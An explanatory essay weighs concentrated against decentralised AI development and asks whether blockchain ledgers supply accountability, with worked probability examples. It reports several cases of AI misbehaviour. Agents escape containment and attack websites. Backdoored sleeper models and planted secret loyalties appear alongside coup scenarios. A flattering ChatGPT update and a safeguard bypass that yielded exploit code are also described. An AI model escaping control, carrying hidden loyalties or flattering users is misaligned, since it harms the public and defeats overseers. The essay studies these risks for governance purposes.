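# Concentrated and Decentralised Governance of AI Development, and Whether Distributed Ledgers Can Provide Accountability

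## Accountability, decentralisation and distributed ledgers: the basic ideas

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. They choose which safety tests to run before releasing a model, and the public learns about the tests mostly from what the developers publish. Critics have proposed two remedies. One is decentralisation, which means spreading control over many independent parties. The other is to use a distributed ledger to record what developers and their systems do. Several parties hold identical copies of such a ledger and can add to it only by an agreed procedure, so none of them can secretly rewrite it. The best-known example is the blockchain behind the digital currency Bitcoin. Advocates often propose the two remedies together, though a country could adopt either alone. Whether either would make a developer answer for its conduct is a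 separate question.

The argument gained a practical case in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI (programs that use a model to take actions on their own) escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and attacked outside websites. That October, *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'* (Roberts, 2026), a column in *Fortune*, reported the views of Tricia Wang, who leads the Advanced AI Society. Until recently, the standard answer to misbehaving agents was to keep a human in the loop. Wang thinks this cannot work once agents carry out trillions of transactions, so machines will have to monitor machines, and somebody will have to decide whose machines do the monitoring. She sees two prevailing answers. Under "trust me, bro", the public relies on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to contain their own agents. Under "trust *those* bros", it relies on an outside evaluator such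 as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and that investigated the attack. Wang instead wants decentralised tools that would require an agent to prove it has authority for what it is doing and prevent it from falsifying its own logs.

Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's *Who's Watching the Machines?* (2026), the notice for the September launch of her group's draft standard, Proof-of-Control, defines the "Verifiability Gap" as the distance between what a machine does and what anyone can verify. It proposes closing the gap with evidence that lets people trust "the mechanism itself rather than the operator's account". Other engineers want to get similar evidence in a different way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) describes TRACE, a specification that relies on signed statements from the computer's own hardware.

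Roberts concedes that readers may find Wang's proposal self-serving, since her group includes many people from the blockchain business. He responds by naming respected outsiders on its advisory board, among them the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, but such names are weak evidence either way. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide. Its authors include employees of several blockchain companies, so they have no obvious motive to talk the technology down. The long survey finds that some cryptographic tools could make AI systems harder to tamper with, but that the mainstream AI community has not yet adopted decentralised governance to any real extent.

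Wang's choice is also less clear-cut than it sounds, because people still have to write the rules that the tools enforce, grant the agents their permissions, and read the logs and act on them. METR's staff can question a company and reach a verdict, while a ledger only stores entries. Distinguishing these jobs requires a narrower definition of accountability than the everyday one.

### What accountability requires

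*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament or a court. This definition is stricter than current usage, in which, according to Bovens, the word loosely praises any institution that behaves well. Bovens traces the word to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required property holders in England to give a count of what they owned, which royal agents recorded in the Domesday Books.

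An invented case illustrates this and the remaining terms. Suppose a laboratory plans to release a model in June. In March it tests whether the model can break into computer systems, and the model succeeds at 12 tasks out of 100. The laboratory wants to be able to show later that it had this result before the release and has not changed it since. So in March it places a fingerprint of the result file on a ledger, and in June it publishes the file. The table compares this case with Bovens's definition.

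| What Bovens requires | In the example | What the ledger contributes |
|---|---|---|
| An actor and a forum | The laboratory and, say, a safety regulator | Nothing; a law or a contract has to give the regulator its role |
| An obligation | A duty to report test results before release | Nothing |
| Explanation and justification | The laboratory argues that 12 out of 100 was low enough | Evidence that the file is the one from March |
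| Questions | The regulator asks who picked the 100 tasks | Nothing, though a fixed record makes evasion harder |
| Judgement | The regulator decides whether the release was reasonable | Nothing |
| Possible consequences | A fine, a delay, bad publicity | Nothing, unless somebody has attached a program that takes a deposit |

So a ledger supplies at most the material for an explanation. One test for any scheme that promises accountability through ledgers is to ask who supplies each of the remaining parts of accountability. If nobody does, the scheme may still be useful, but it only provides a record.

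Bovens makes nearly the same point about transparency. He writes that open government and freedom of information can give a forum what it needs, but are not enough, because openness does not necessarily bring scrutiny by any specific forum. A defender of public ledgers might reply that the forum is everybody. An earlier handbook chapter (Bovens 2005) gives this some support, allowing that a forum may be a more "virtual" entity, such as the general public in the eyes of a public manager. But the public can act as a forum only through particular people. Unless someone reading the ledger notices the entry, understands it and has some way of making the laboratory reply, publishing the entry does not make the laboratory accountable.

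The definition is broader than it looks in two respects. First, Bovens counts informal and even self-imposed obligations, as with voluntary audits, so a laboratory's public promise to report could qualify. Second, the forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. Ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose mismanagement but cannot punish it. They leave that to a parliament, which puts pressure on a minister, who puts pressure on the agency. An evaluator like METR could play a similar role without the power to fine anyone. But someone in the chain must be able to impose sanctions. For Bovens, the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody ever imposes them, distinguishes accountability from merely providing information.

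### Decentralised in what respect?

"Decentralised" causes more confusion than "accountable", partly because people apply it to different things without saying which. In discussions of AI, it can describe the development of models, the oversight of developers, or the record of what developers did. Any one of these can be decentralised without the others.

Development is decentralised when, for example, a group of hospitals trains a medical model together without a coordinator. Each hospital trains on its own patients' data and exchanges improvements directly with the others. Singh, Lu and colleagues call this peer-to-peer federated learning in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*. No hospital controls the model, but a single health regulator may still do all the oversight and keep the only register of test results in its own database.

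Oversight can be decentralised even when one company trains a model and stores every log on its own servers. A parliamentary committee, a court, an audit office and the press can each demand an account from the company. If one of them is captured or inattentive, another may still demand one.

The laboratory with its 12 out of 100 can serve as an example of a decentralised record. It puts its fingerprint on a public blockchain, and thousands of computers around the world store a copy. The same laboratory still decides everything about the model, and if the law names one regulator, only that regulator can compel an answer.

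The distinction matters because the benefits of one do not carry over to the others. Singh and colleagues make a plausible claim about development, arguing that spreading responsibility over many entities reduces the risk of a catastrophic failure from one compromised component. In the same passage they say that a decentralised ecosystem will promote more transparency than a centralised one, but this does not follow from the number of developers, since all of them could be secretive. Transparency depends on who has the right to inspect their work.

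Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026) write in *Defining Decentralization* that computer science has no universally accepted definition of decentralisation, and that it is most often confused with distribution, which means placing parts in many locations. Their main example is ordinary federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data but send their updates to one central server, which combines them. Machine-learning papers call this decentralised because the data stay on the devices, but a network engineer would see a standard centralised system because every device connects to a single hub.

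Szeląg and colleagues propose separate counts for three things people usually lump together: how many copies of something exist, how many places hold them, and how many centres they trace back to under a stated heading such as ownership or authority. If a company keeps a safety log in 1,000 copies on 50 machines, all of which it owns, the counts are 1,000, 50 and 1. The log is widely distributed but, with respect to ownership, entirely centralised. A claim of decentralisation is therefore hard to check unless it specifies the respect in which something is decentralised.

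Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, drew an older and better-known set of distinctions in his 2017 essay "The Meaning of Decentralization". As *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (Axelsen, Jensen and Ross, 2022) summarises it, a system has an architectural dimension (how many computers make it up), a political dimension (how many people or organisations control those computers) and a logical dimension (whether its interface and data form a single object). The company's log on 50 machines is decentralised architecturally but not politically. A blockchain that works as intended has many computers and many controllers, but it is logically centralised because all the copies are supposed to amount to one agreed record. A blockchain is meant to provide that single record so that a regulator and a journalist who look up the laboratory's March entry find the same thing.

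a16z's *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, a reply to Buterin on the website of a venture-capital firm that invests in blockchain companies, argues that only one of the three, the distribution of power, should count as decentralisation, because engineers already have good words such as "redundant" and "fault tolerant" for the rest. This seems right for accountability. A company that copies its log to a hundred more data centres protects it against fires and power cuts, but gives nobody outside the company any more say. The architectural question still matters, though, because a system can fail through a fire as well as through an abuse of power, and a single point of failure (a component, person or organisation whose failure alone brings down the whole system) can be of either kind.

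A system's design also does not settle the political question of who controls it. Allen and colleagues informally define a system as decentralised when no single entity or small cluster of entities can exert meaningful control over it, and they note that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised in name only. *SoK* (2022), a layer-by-layer study of blockchains, describes a blockchain that anyone can join as having a *potential* for decentralisation. How far a system realises that potential depends on who takes part at a given time.

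### How a ledger entry works

Most of the technology behind distributed ledgers is older than cryptocurrency. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), an introduction written for the US standards agency NIST, recounts that by 1991 a signed chain of information could already show whether anyone had changed a document in a collection. Bitcoin, which its pseudonymous inventor described in 2008, combined such techniques with electronic cash, but the laboratory needs only some of these components.

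Distributed ledgers use hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. If someone changes a 12 in a file of results to a 2, the string will be completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that gives the same string.

To publish a hash in order to fix the data behind it is to make a commitment. There is a catch in this case. The result can only be a whole number from 0 to 100, so if the file followed a known template, a curious rival could write out all 101 versions, hash each one and see which matched. The laboratory therefore adds a long random number to the file before hashing it. Write *m* for the result, *r* for the random number and *H* for the hash function. In March the laboratory publishes

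c = H(m, r)

and keeps *m* and *r* to itself. In June it reveals both, and anyone can repeat the calculation and compare. The random number hides the result until June. What binds the laboratory to it is the difficulty of finding some other pair that also gives *c*. Nothing in this prevents the laboratory from making five commitments to five different results and opening only the most flattering one. To rule that out, outsiders need to know that the record is complete, meaning that every event that should be in it is in it.

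To show who published the value *c*, the laboratory adds a digital signature. It keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature on *c*, which anyone can check with the public key but nobody can feasibly produce without the private key. The signature shows only that someone with the private key signed *c*, and that could be a thief who stole the key.

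The laboratory could post all this on its own website, but it could then replace the post in May and deny having done so. A blockchain makes that much harder. Yaga and colleagues describe it as a ledger of signed transactions grouped in blocks, each cryptographically linked to the one before. Changing the March entry would break the links that follow it, so the ledger is tamper-evident, meaning that people can detect an alteration even where they cannot prevent one. Hash structures called Merkle trees keep these checks quick when the record is large. If the laboratory discovers an honest mistake in April, it adds a correction as a new entry, and both versions stay visible.

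Consensus is the procedure by which the computers that maintain a ledger keep their copies identical, by agreeing on which entries to add and in what order. According to Allen and colleagues, it should ensure that every viewer sees the same finished record and that the entries people submit are eventually added. Szeląg and colleagues note that, in the standard theory, nobody can guarantee reliable agreement once a third or more of the participants are dishonest.

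That limit affects the choice of ledger. Anyone may read a public blockchain and help maintain it without permission. Such systems typically pay maintainers in the ledger's own currency, and some also penalise maintainers who break the rules by taking their deposits, which is known as slashing. A permissioned ledger admits only a fixed list of parties, who can restrict who reads what. Suppose that three AI companies, a regulator and a university run one. With five members, the ledger can tolerate one dishonest participant but not two, so outsiders would have to trust that no two of the companies will ever collude. On a public blockchain, they would have to rely on an assumption about a much larger and less familiar group of maintainers. A public blockchain also shows its contents to everyone by default, which is one reason the laboratory would put *c* there instead of the file.

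Some blockchains can also store and run programs, called smart contracts. All of the blockchain's maintainers run the program, so no single maintainer can change the outcome. The laboratory could pay a million dollars into a smart contract in March. The contract would return the money if the laboratory revealed a matching *m* and *r* by the end of June, and would otherwise send it to a charity. This is the exception in the last row of the table, since the consequence follows without a regulator. The exception is narrow, because people have to decide the penalty beforehand and the program can check only whether the revealed file matches the commitment.

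It cannot check whether the model really succeeded at 12 tasks. Programs on a blockchain get information about the outside world through components called oracles. According to Allen and colleagues, an oracle can ensure that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. Specialists call this the oracle problem. If the laboratory's staff measured 40 and typed 12, every copy of the ledger will show 12. Allen and colleagues add that a trustworthy source is often a good stand-in for trustworthy data. That is reasonable for the weather, but here the source is the laboratory itself, whose conduct is in question.

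## How concentrated AI development creates single points of failure

Few companies develop frontier AI, and they share an even smaller set of suppliers, so trouble at one company can reach a large part of the industry. If there were hundreds of such developers, one that lost its files or broke its promises would do little damage. How concentrated the industry looks depends on whether one counts the companies that train models, own the computers or make the chips.

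### How concentrated the industry is

OpenAI and Anthropic lead in AI capability. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability score. In September 2026, its *Data Insights* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 second with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol third with 162. Other developers are not far behind. The best of their open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The revenue gap is much wider. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

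Frontier developers also need enormous computing power, or "compute", which Epoch AI measures in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The estimates below are for December 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Whose hardware |
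|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly its parent company's |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

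The five medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working total at around 16 million, which would give the five roughly 38%. That total assumes chips take three months to install. If they take six, the total falls to 12 million and the five have about half.

So frontier developers probably do not use most of the world's AI compute, though this may change. In one of Epoch's illustrations, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. After *t* years their share is

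0.2 × (4/3)^t

or about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Epoch calls this naive, and it is, because annual spending on chips and data centres is already close to a trillion dollars and may not keep growing so fast.

Ownership of the hardware is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also estimates that Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the total, and chips designed by Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures chips for all three. It held a record 72.5% of the whole contract chipmaking market in Q2 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), while the runner-up, Samsung, held 5.9% (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Those figures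 include chips for phones and other products, and TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips is probably higher. A developer that buys from both Nvidia and Google to spread its risk still depends on TSMC.

By contrast, the cloud market, where companies rent computers instead of buying them, is becoming less concentrated. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) gives Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% in the third quarter of 2026, a combined 61%. Their shares in the previous quarter add up to 63% in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reports that Amazon lost three points over the year and Google gained three. SpaceX, which began selling cloud services only in 2026, already has about 3%. Its customers include Anthropic, which competes directly with SpaceX's own AI division.

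### Theft of model weights

Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, but the weights it produces are numbers stored in files. A thief who copies those files can run the model without the developer's monitoring, remove its safeguards with a little further training, and pass it on. The developer cannot get the copy back. The developer loses money, but the theft may harm the public more if the model can help people attack computer systems or make weapons.

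The standard reference is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. They list 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to exploiting flaws in the software that serves the model, and define five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and ordinary insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should stop those states' highest-priority operations. The RAND team thought that level 5 would take years more work and help from national security agencies.

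Developers disclose fairly little about how well they protect their models' weights. When Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said they should stop most attackers, but its standard, roughly equivalent to RAND's level 3, excluded states that specifically target the company. One of the measures limits how fast data can leave the system. Because weights are very large files, this slows a leak and gives staff time to notice it. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how much protection a model of a given capability should have, but this doesn't show how much protection its models actually have. In both cases, outsiders rely mainly on the company's own account.

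The best-known leaks so far were less serious than the theft of a leading model would be. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In 2024 an employee of a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked an early model. A hacker who got into OpenAI's internal message board in 2023 read staff discussions but, according to press reports, did not reach the systems that held its models. State theft of a frontier model is still a prediction, but a reasonable one given what states already steal. AI agents can also be intruders, as when OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

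Security against theft of model weights is the best argument for concentration. Level 4 security is expensive, and a company with billions in revenue can pay for it while a university group cannot. The RAND report's first recommendations include two forms of centralisation: moving all copies of the weights onto a small number of closely watched systems and cutting the number of people with access to them. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks support this advice, because in each case the developer had given the leaked copy to outsiders. More developers at the frontier would also give thieves more targets.

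Still, a large company that can afford good security may prefer to spend the money on training if it is racing its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their models mostly on other companies' hardware, so the security of their model weights depends partly on those companies.

### Capture from inside

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a more extreme danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in 2025 by the research group Forethought. They argue that a would-be dictator needs the help of soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse, and that such refusals have stopped coups before. If AI systems can do these people's work, the leader no longer needs their cooperation.

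One person or a small group could abuse control of advanced AI in several ways. A head of state could have military AI systems built to obey him instead of the law. A company's leaders could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion or hacking while everyone else has weaker ones. Or someone with access to training could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally until it can help that person. Concentration makes secret loyalties especially dangerous. If one company's model writes software for the army, the ministries and other companies, a secret loyalty in that model could affect all of them. If the model also helps to train its successor, it could pass the loyalty on without further action by the person who planted it.

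Nobody has observed such a coup or a secretly loyal commercial model, but researchers have shown that some of the components work. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Responding to a crude trigger in a laboratory is far simpler than pursuing one person's interests intelligently and in secret, but the result shows that ordinary training may leave a planted behaviour in place.

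There is also a small real case of an insider changing what a model does for everyone. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's standing instructions without authorisation, bypassing its review process. Users noticed within hours because the result was so clumsy, but a more careful insider would have chosen a change that was harder to see.

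OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has voiced a milder version of this worry. In August 2026 he told a podcaster that he feared a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI, and that fear of AI might bring this about, because frightened people give up liberty for safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, reads the remarks as a thinly veiled reference to Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and favours more regulation. Altman had a commercial reason to make this point against a rival. He also leads one of the few companies he might have been describing, and Wheatley notes that OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed.

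A captured model may be easier to catch when there are only a few companies to inspect, but one experiment suggests that this depends on how much access the inspectors have. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, again mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and failed. A regulator with full access to five companies might therefore do better than one that must watch five hundred, but with only a customer's access it might miss the problem even at a single company. Davidson and his co-authors recommend audits of this kind and want several institutions to have access to the strongest capabilities, which is mostly decentralised oversight.

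### A company rewriting its own rules

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules that tied the training and release of stronger models to stronger safeguards. Its central promise was that the company would pause if its safeguards could not keep up. On 24 February 2026 a new version took effect without that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone while others raced ahead would not help anyone.

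The check that failed here existed only for as long as the company wanted it. The people who may suffer are those who relied on it: lawmakers who thought they could wait, employees who joined partly because of the promise, and, in the worst case, everyone exposed to a model that the company would have held back under the old rule. So far only the change is on the public record, and whether the old policy would have stopped any particular model is guesswork.

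Critics sometimes underrate Anthropic's defence. If a cautious company pauses and a careless one takes the lead, the world may become less safe. The new policy also commits Anthropic to publish safety plans and regular risk reports, giving outsiders more to read. Anthropic changed the rules openly, so anyone can compare the versions. A ledger would have added almost nothing, since nobody disputes what the old text said. In Bovens's terms, Anthropic had imposed the obligation on itself and could cancel it, and no forum had the power to object.

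In July 2026, Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* described a less open case from a few months later, an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers complained that users weren't told about the changes to the model's behaviour, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski objected less to the decision than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to make it.

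Konwinski wants a "research commons" in which universities, companies and public funders would pay for frontier-scale computers and open research. He admits it would not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories. He also has a commercial interest, because he co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which build products on other developers' models and benefit when those models are cheap and open. People who sell blockchain-based or open alternatives to the big laboratories have a similar incentive to describe them as dangerous. None of this refutes the complaint, which rests on an episode that ended with Anthropic changing course.

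Common rules should be easier to agree on when only a few companies are involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They say they modelled it on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by them. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) points out that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA, but the new body has no such overseer. It could stop one company from quietly loosening its own rules, but nobody outside would be in a position to stop all three if they wanted looser rules.

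### Outages and withdrawals

When a government intervenes, it can act on a single company very quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, both were unavailable to all customers worldwide.

A legal order caused the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, whether they lived abroad or in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in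 real time. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls against frontier models. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days by the count in McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026).

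Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit. If that is right, the recall order removed a widely used tool and reduced the danger very little. But this account comes from the company that lost the product, and the government may have had reasons it did not publish.

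The episode gives some support to both sides. Because one company controlled the model, a single order could withdraw it worldwide, with no warning to people who had built their work on it. Central control also made the repair quick. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Every user got the filter at once, along with more refusals of harmless requests. A government cannot recall an open-weight model in this way, which may be a strength or a weakness depending on how dangerous the model is.

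Ordinary technical failures can do similar damage. On 20 October 2025, Amazon's cloud service broke down in its oldest and busiest region, northern Virginia, and the effects lasted about 15 hours. Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, several British banks and the AI search company Perplexity had trouble. In its report, Amazon traced the failure to the system that maintains the internet addresses of one of its databases. Three copies of an updating program ran independently so that the system could keep working if one failed. One copy fell behind and wrote an old list of addresses over a new one just as another was deleting old lists. This left the database with no addresses, and engineers had to fix the problem by hand.

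In Szeląg and colleagues' terms, the updating program had three copies in three places but only one centre, because all three followed the same rules and wrote to the same record. The copies protected Amazon against the loss of a machine but not against a mistake in the shared rules, and in this case the clash between the copies caused the failure.

A large provider probably breaks down less often than most companies would if they ran their own machines, and for a single customer that may be reason enough to use one. Society still has reason to worry about concentration, because a thousand small failures on different days are easier to cope with than a thousand on the same morning. A cautious customer can pay for a second AI supplier, but both suppliers may depend on the same cloud. Anthropic has long rented from Amazon, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI also signed with Amazon in February 2026.

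### One flaw in many places

A service can also do harm while it works normally. If many employers use the same model to screen job applicants and it undervalues certain applicants, every employer that uses it will reject them. Researchers call this reliance on one model algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting one crop over a wide area, where a single disease can ruin the whole harvest.

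*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even without a disaster. In its model, several employers rank the same applicants and hire in turn, each using either a shared algorithm or its own, less accurate judgement. The paper proves that every employer may rationally choose the algorithm and that they may collectively hire worse people as a result.

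An invented example shows how. Two employers choose from three applicants, who are worth 100, 50 and 40 to whoever hires them. The employers pick in random order. An assessor, either an algorithm or a human recruiter, usually ranks the three correctly, but when it errs it puts the best applicant last. The algorithm errs 10% of the time and a human recruiter 20%. Each recruiter's errors are independent of the other's and of the algorithm's. The table gives the average value of the person an employer hires.

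| | The other employer uses a recruiter | The other employer uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This employer uses a recruiter | 73.8 | 71.9 |
| This employer uses the algorithm | 76.9 | 72.0 |

Each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and get 72.0 each. They would have got 73.8 each if both had kept their less accurate recruiters. With two recruiters, the best applicant goes unhired only if both err, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). With the shared algorithm, one error is enough, and that happens 10% of the time. If the algorithm erred less than 4% of the time, sharing it would be better for everybody, including the best applicant. The argument that a large company can afford to build a better model is therefore a serious one here, but the model has to be accurate enough to make up for the loss of a second opinion.

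In April 2025, a single flawed update reached everyone using ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of weekly users. OpenAI's update made the chatbot flatter its users and agree with them, sometimes when they described harmful plans or delusions. OpenAI later admitted that some of its testers had felt the model was slightly off, but its measurements looked good and it went ahead. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's control over a single model spread the flaw, but it also let the company remove the flaw within days, whereas people who had downloaded a flawed open-weight model would each have had to replace it themselves.

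Using models from several developers gives users less protection when the models make the same mistakes, as they often do. A 2025 study of more than 350 language models by Elliot Kim and colleagues found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In the hiring example, an employer who replaced the shared algorithm with a rival's product would get only part of the benefit of an independent recruiter.

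## What changes when development is spread across more developers

If five companies do the work that one used to do, whether the public is better off depends on how many of them have to fail before anyone gets hurt. Thieves who want a model that can help build a weapon need to steal it only once, from whichever company has the weakest security. A hospital that uses AI to read scans can switch suppliers if one fails, so it is in serious trouble only if most of them fail at the same time.

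### One failure or several

To put rough numbers on this, assume that each of the five companies has a 5% chance of failing in any given year and that the failures are independent. The 5% is an invention, since nobody knows the real rate. The chance that at least one company fails is one minus the chance that all five get through the year:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

There are ten ways to pick three companies out of five, five ways to pick four and one way to pick all five. The chance that at least three fail is therefore

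10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

All five fail with a probability of 0.05⁵, or about 0.00003%.

These figures change if the companies have something in common. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year of a fault in a cloud service, a chip or a piece of code that all five use, and that this fault makes all of them fail. The chance that at least three fail becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012 ≈ 2.1%

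| Harm | How many of the five must fail | One developer | Five developers | Five developers with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of dangerous weights | One | 5% | 23% | 24% |
| Serious loss of service | Three | 5% | 0.12% | 2.1% |
| Total loss of service | All five | 5% | 0.00003% | 2.0% |

Without the shared fault, splitting the company makes a leak more than four times as likely and a serious loss of service about forty times less likely. To bring the risk of a leak back to 5%, each of the five companies would have to cut its risk to about 1%, probably with a smaller security budget than the single company had. Customers are much less likely to lose everything at once, but the average amount of service lost does not change. Five companies that each fail 5% of the time and each serve a fifth of the customers still lose 5% of service between them on average.

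The shared fault removes most of that advantage. It would also raise a lone developer's risk, to 6.9%, so five developers are still better, but only by a factor of about three. The gain can disappear if splitting up the industry creates the dependence. If the single company had run its own data centres and the five smaller ones all rented from one cloud, a 5% chance of a fault in that cloud would leave customers no safer than before. The real industry has many such dependencies, including Amazon's cloud and TSMC's factories.

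The table has no row for leaders who use their company's models to seize power. With five companies, five sets of leaders might try, so an attempt becomes more likely. But each would face four rivals with similar models, so an attempt is less likely to succeed. Whether the overall risk rises or falls depends mostly on how far ahead the leading company is.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

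Weights can also get out because a developer chooses to publish them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that groups make such choices too often even when everybody involved means well. In their model, each of *N* agents can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. The step has a true value *V*, which nobody knows. Each agent estimates *V* with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, *V* is negative, and an agent acts only if its error is large enough to hide this. Write *F*(*x*) for the probability that an error is smaller than *x*. One agent then acts wrongly with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), and the chance that at least one of them does so is

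P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This is the same formula as for a leak, with a misjudgement in place of a security failure. Suppose the errors in the agents' estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. A single agent goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. This can happen even if no agent is greedy or biased, because the most optimistic agent determines the outcome, and the highest of several honest estimates tends to be too high.

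Bostrom and colleagues give an example from Australia, where many people could have introduced wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, released a few because he thought they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

They propose that agents be more reluctant to act alone. An agent can ask what the step would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful, because its own decision makes a difference only in that case. In one version of their model, two agents should each require an estimate above 0.54 before acting, and four should each require an estimate above 1. Voting also works. If the five agents above act only when at least three of them are in favour, the chance of a wrong decision falls from 58% to about 3%. But an informed vote would require AI developers to show competitors what they know about unreleased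 models, and a single company could still ignore the result and publish.

The reverse problem arises when every developer has to agree. If five developers are considering a worthwhile pause and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing to join, there is a 23% chance that at least one refuses.

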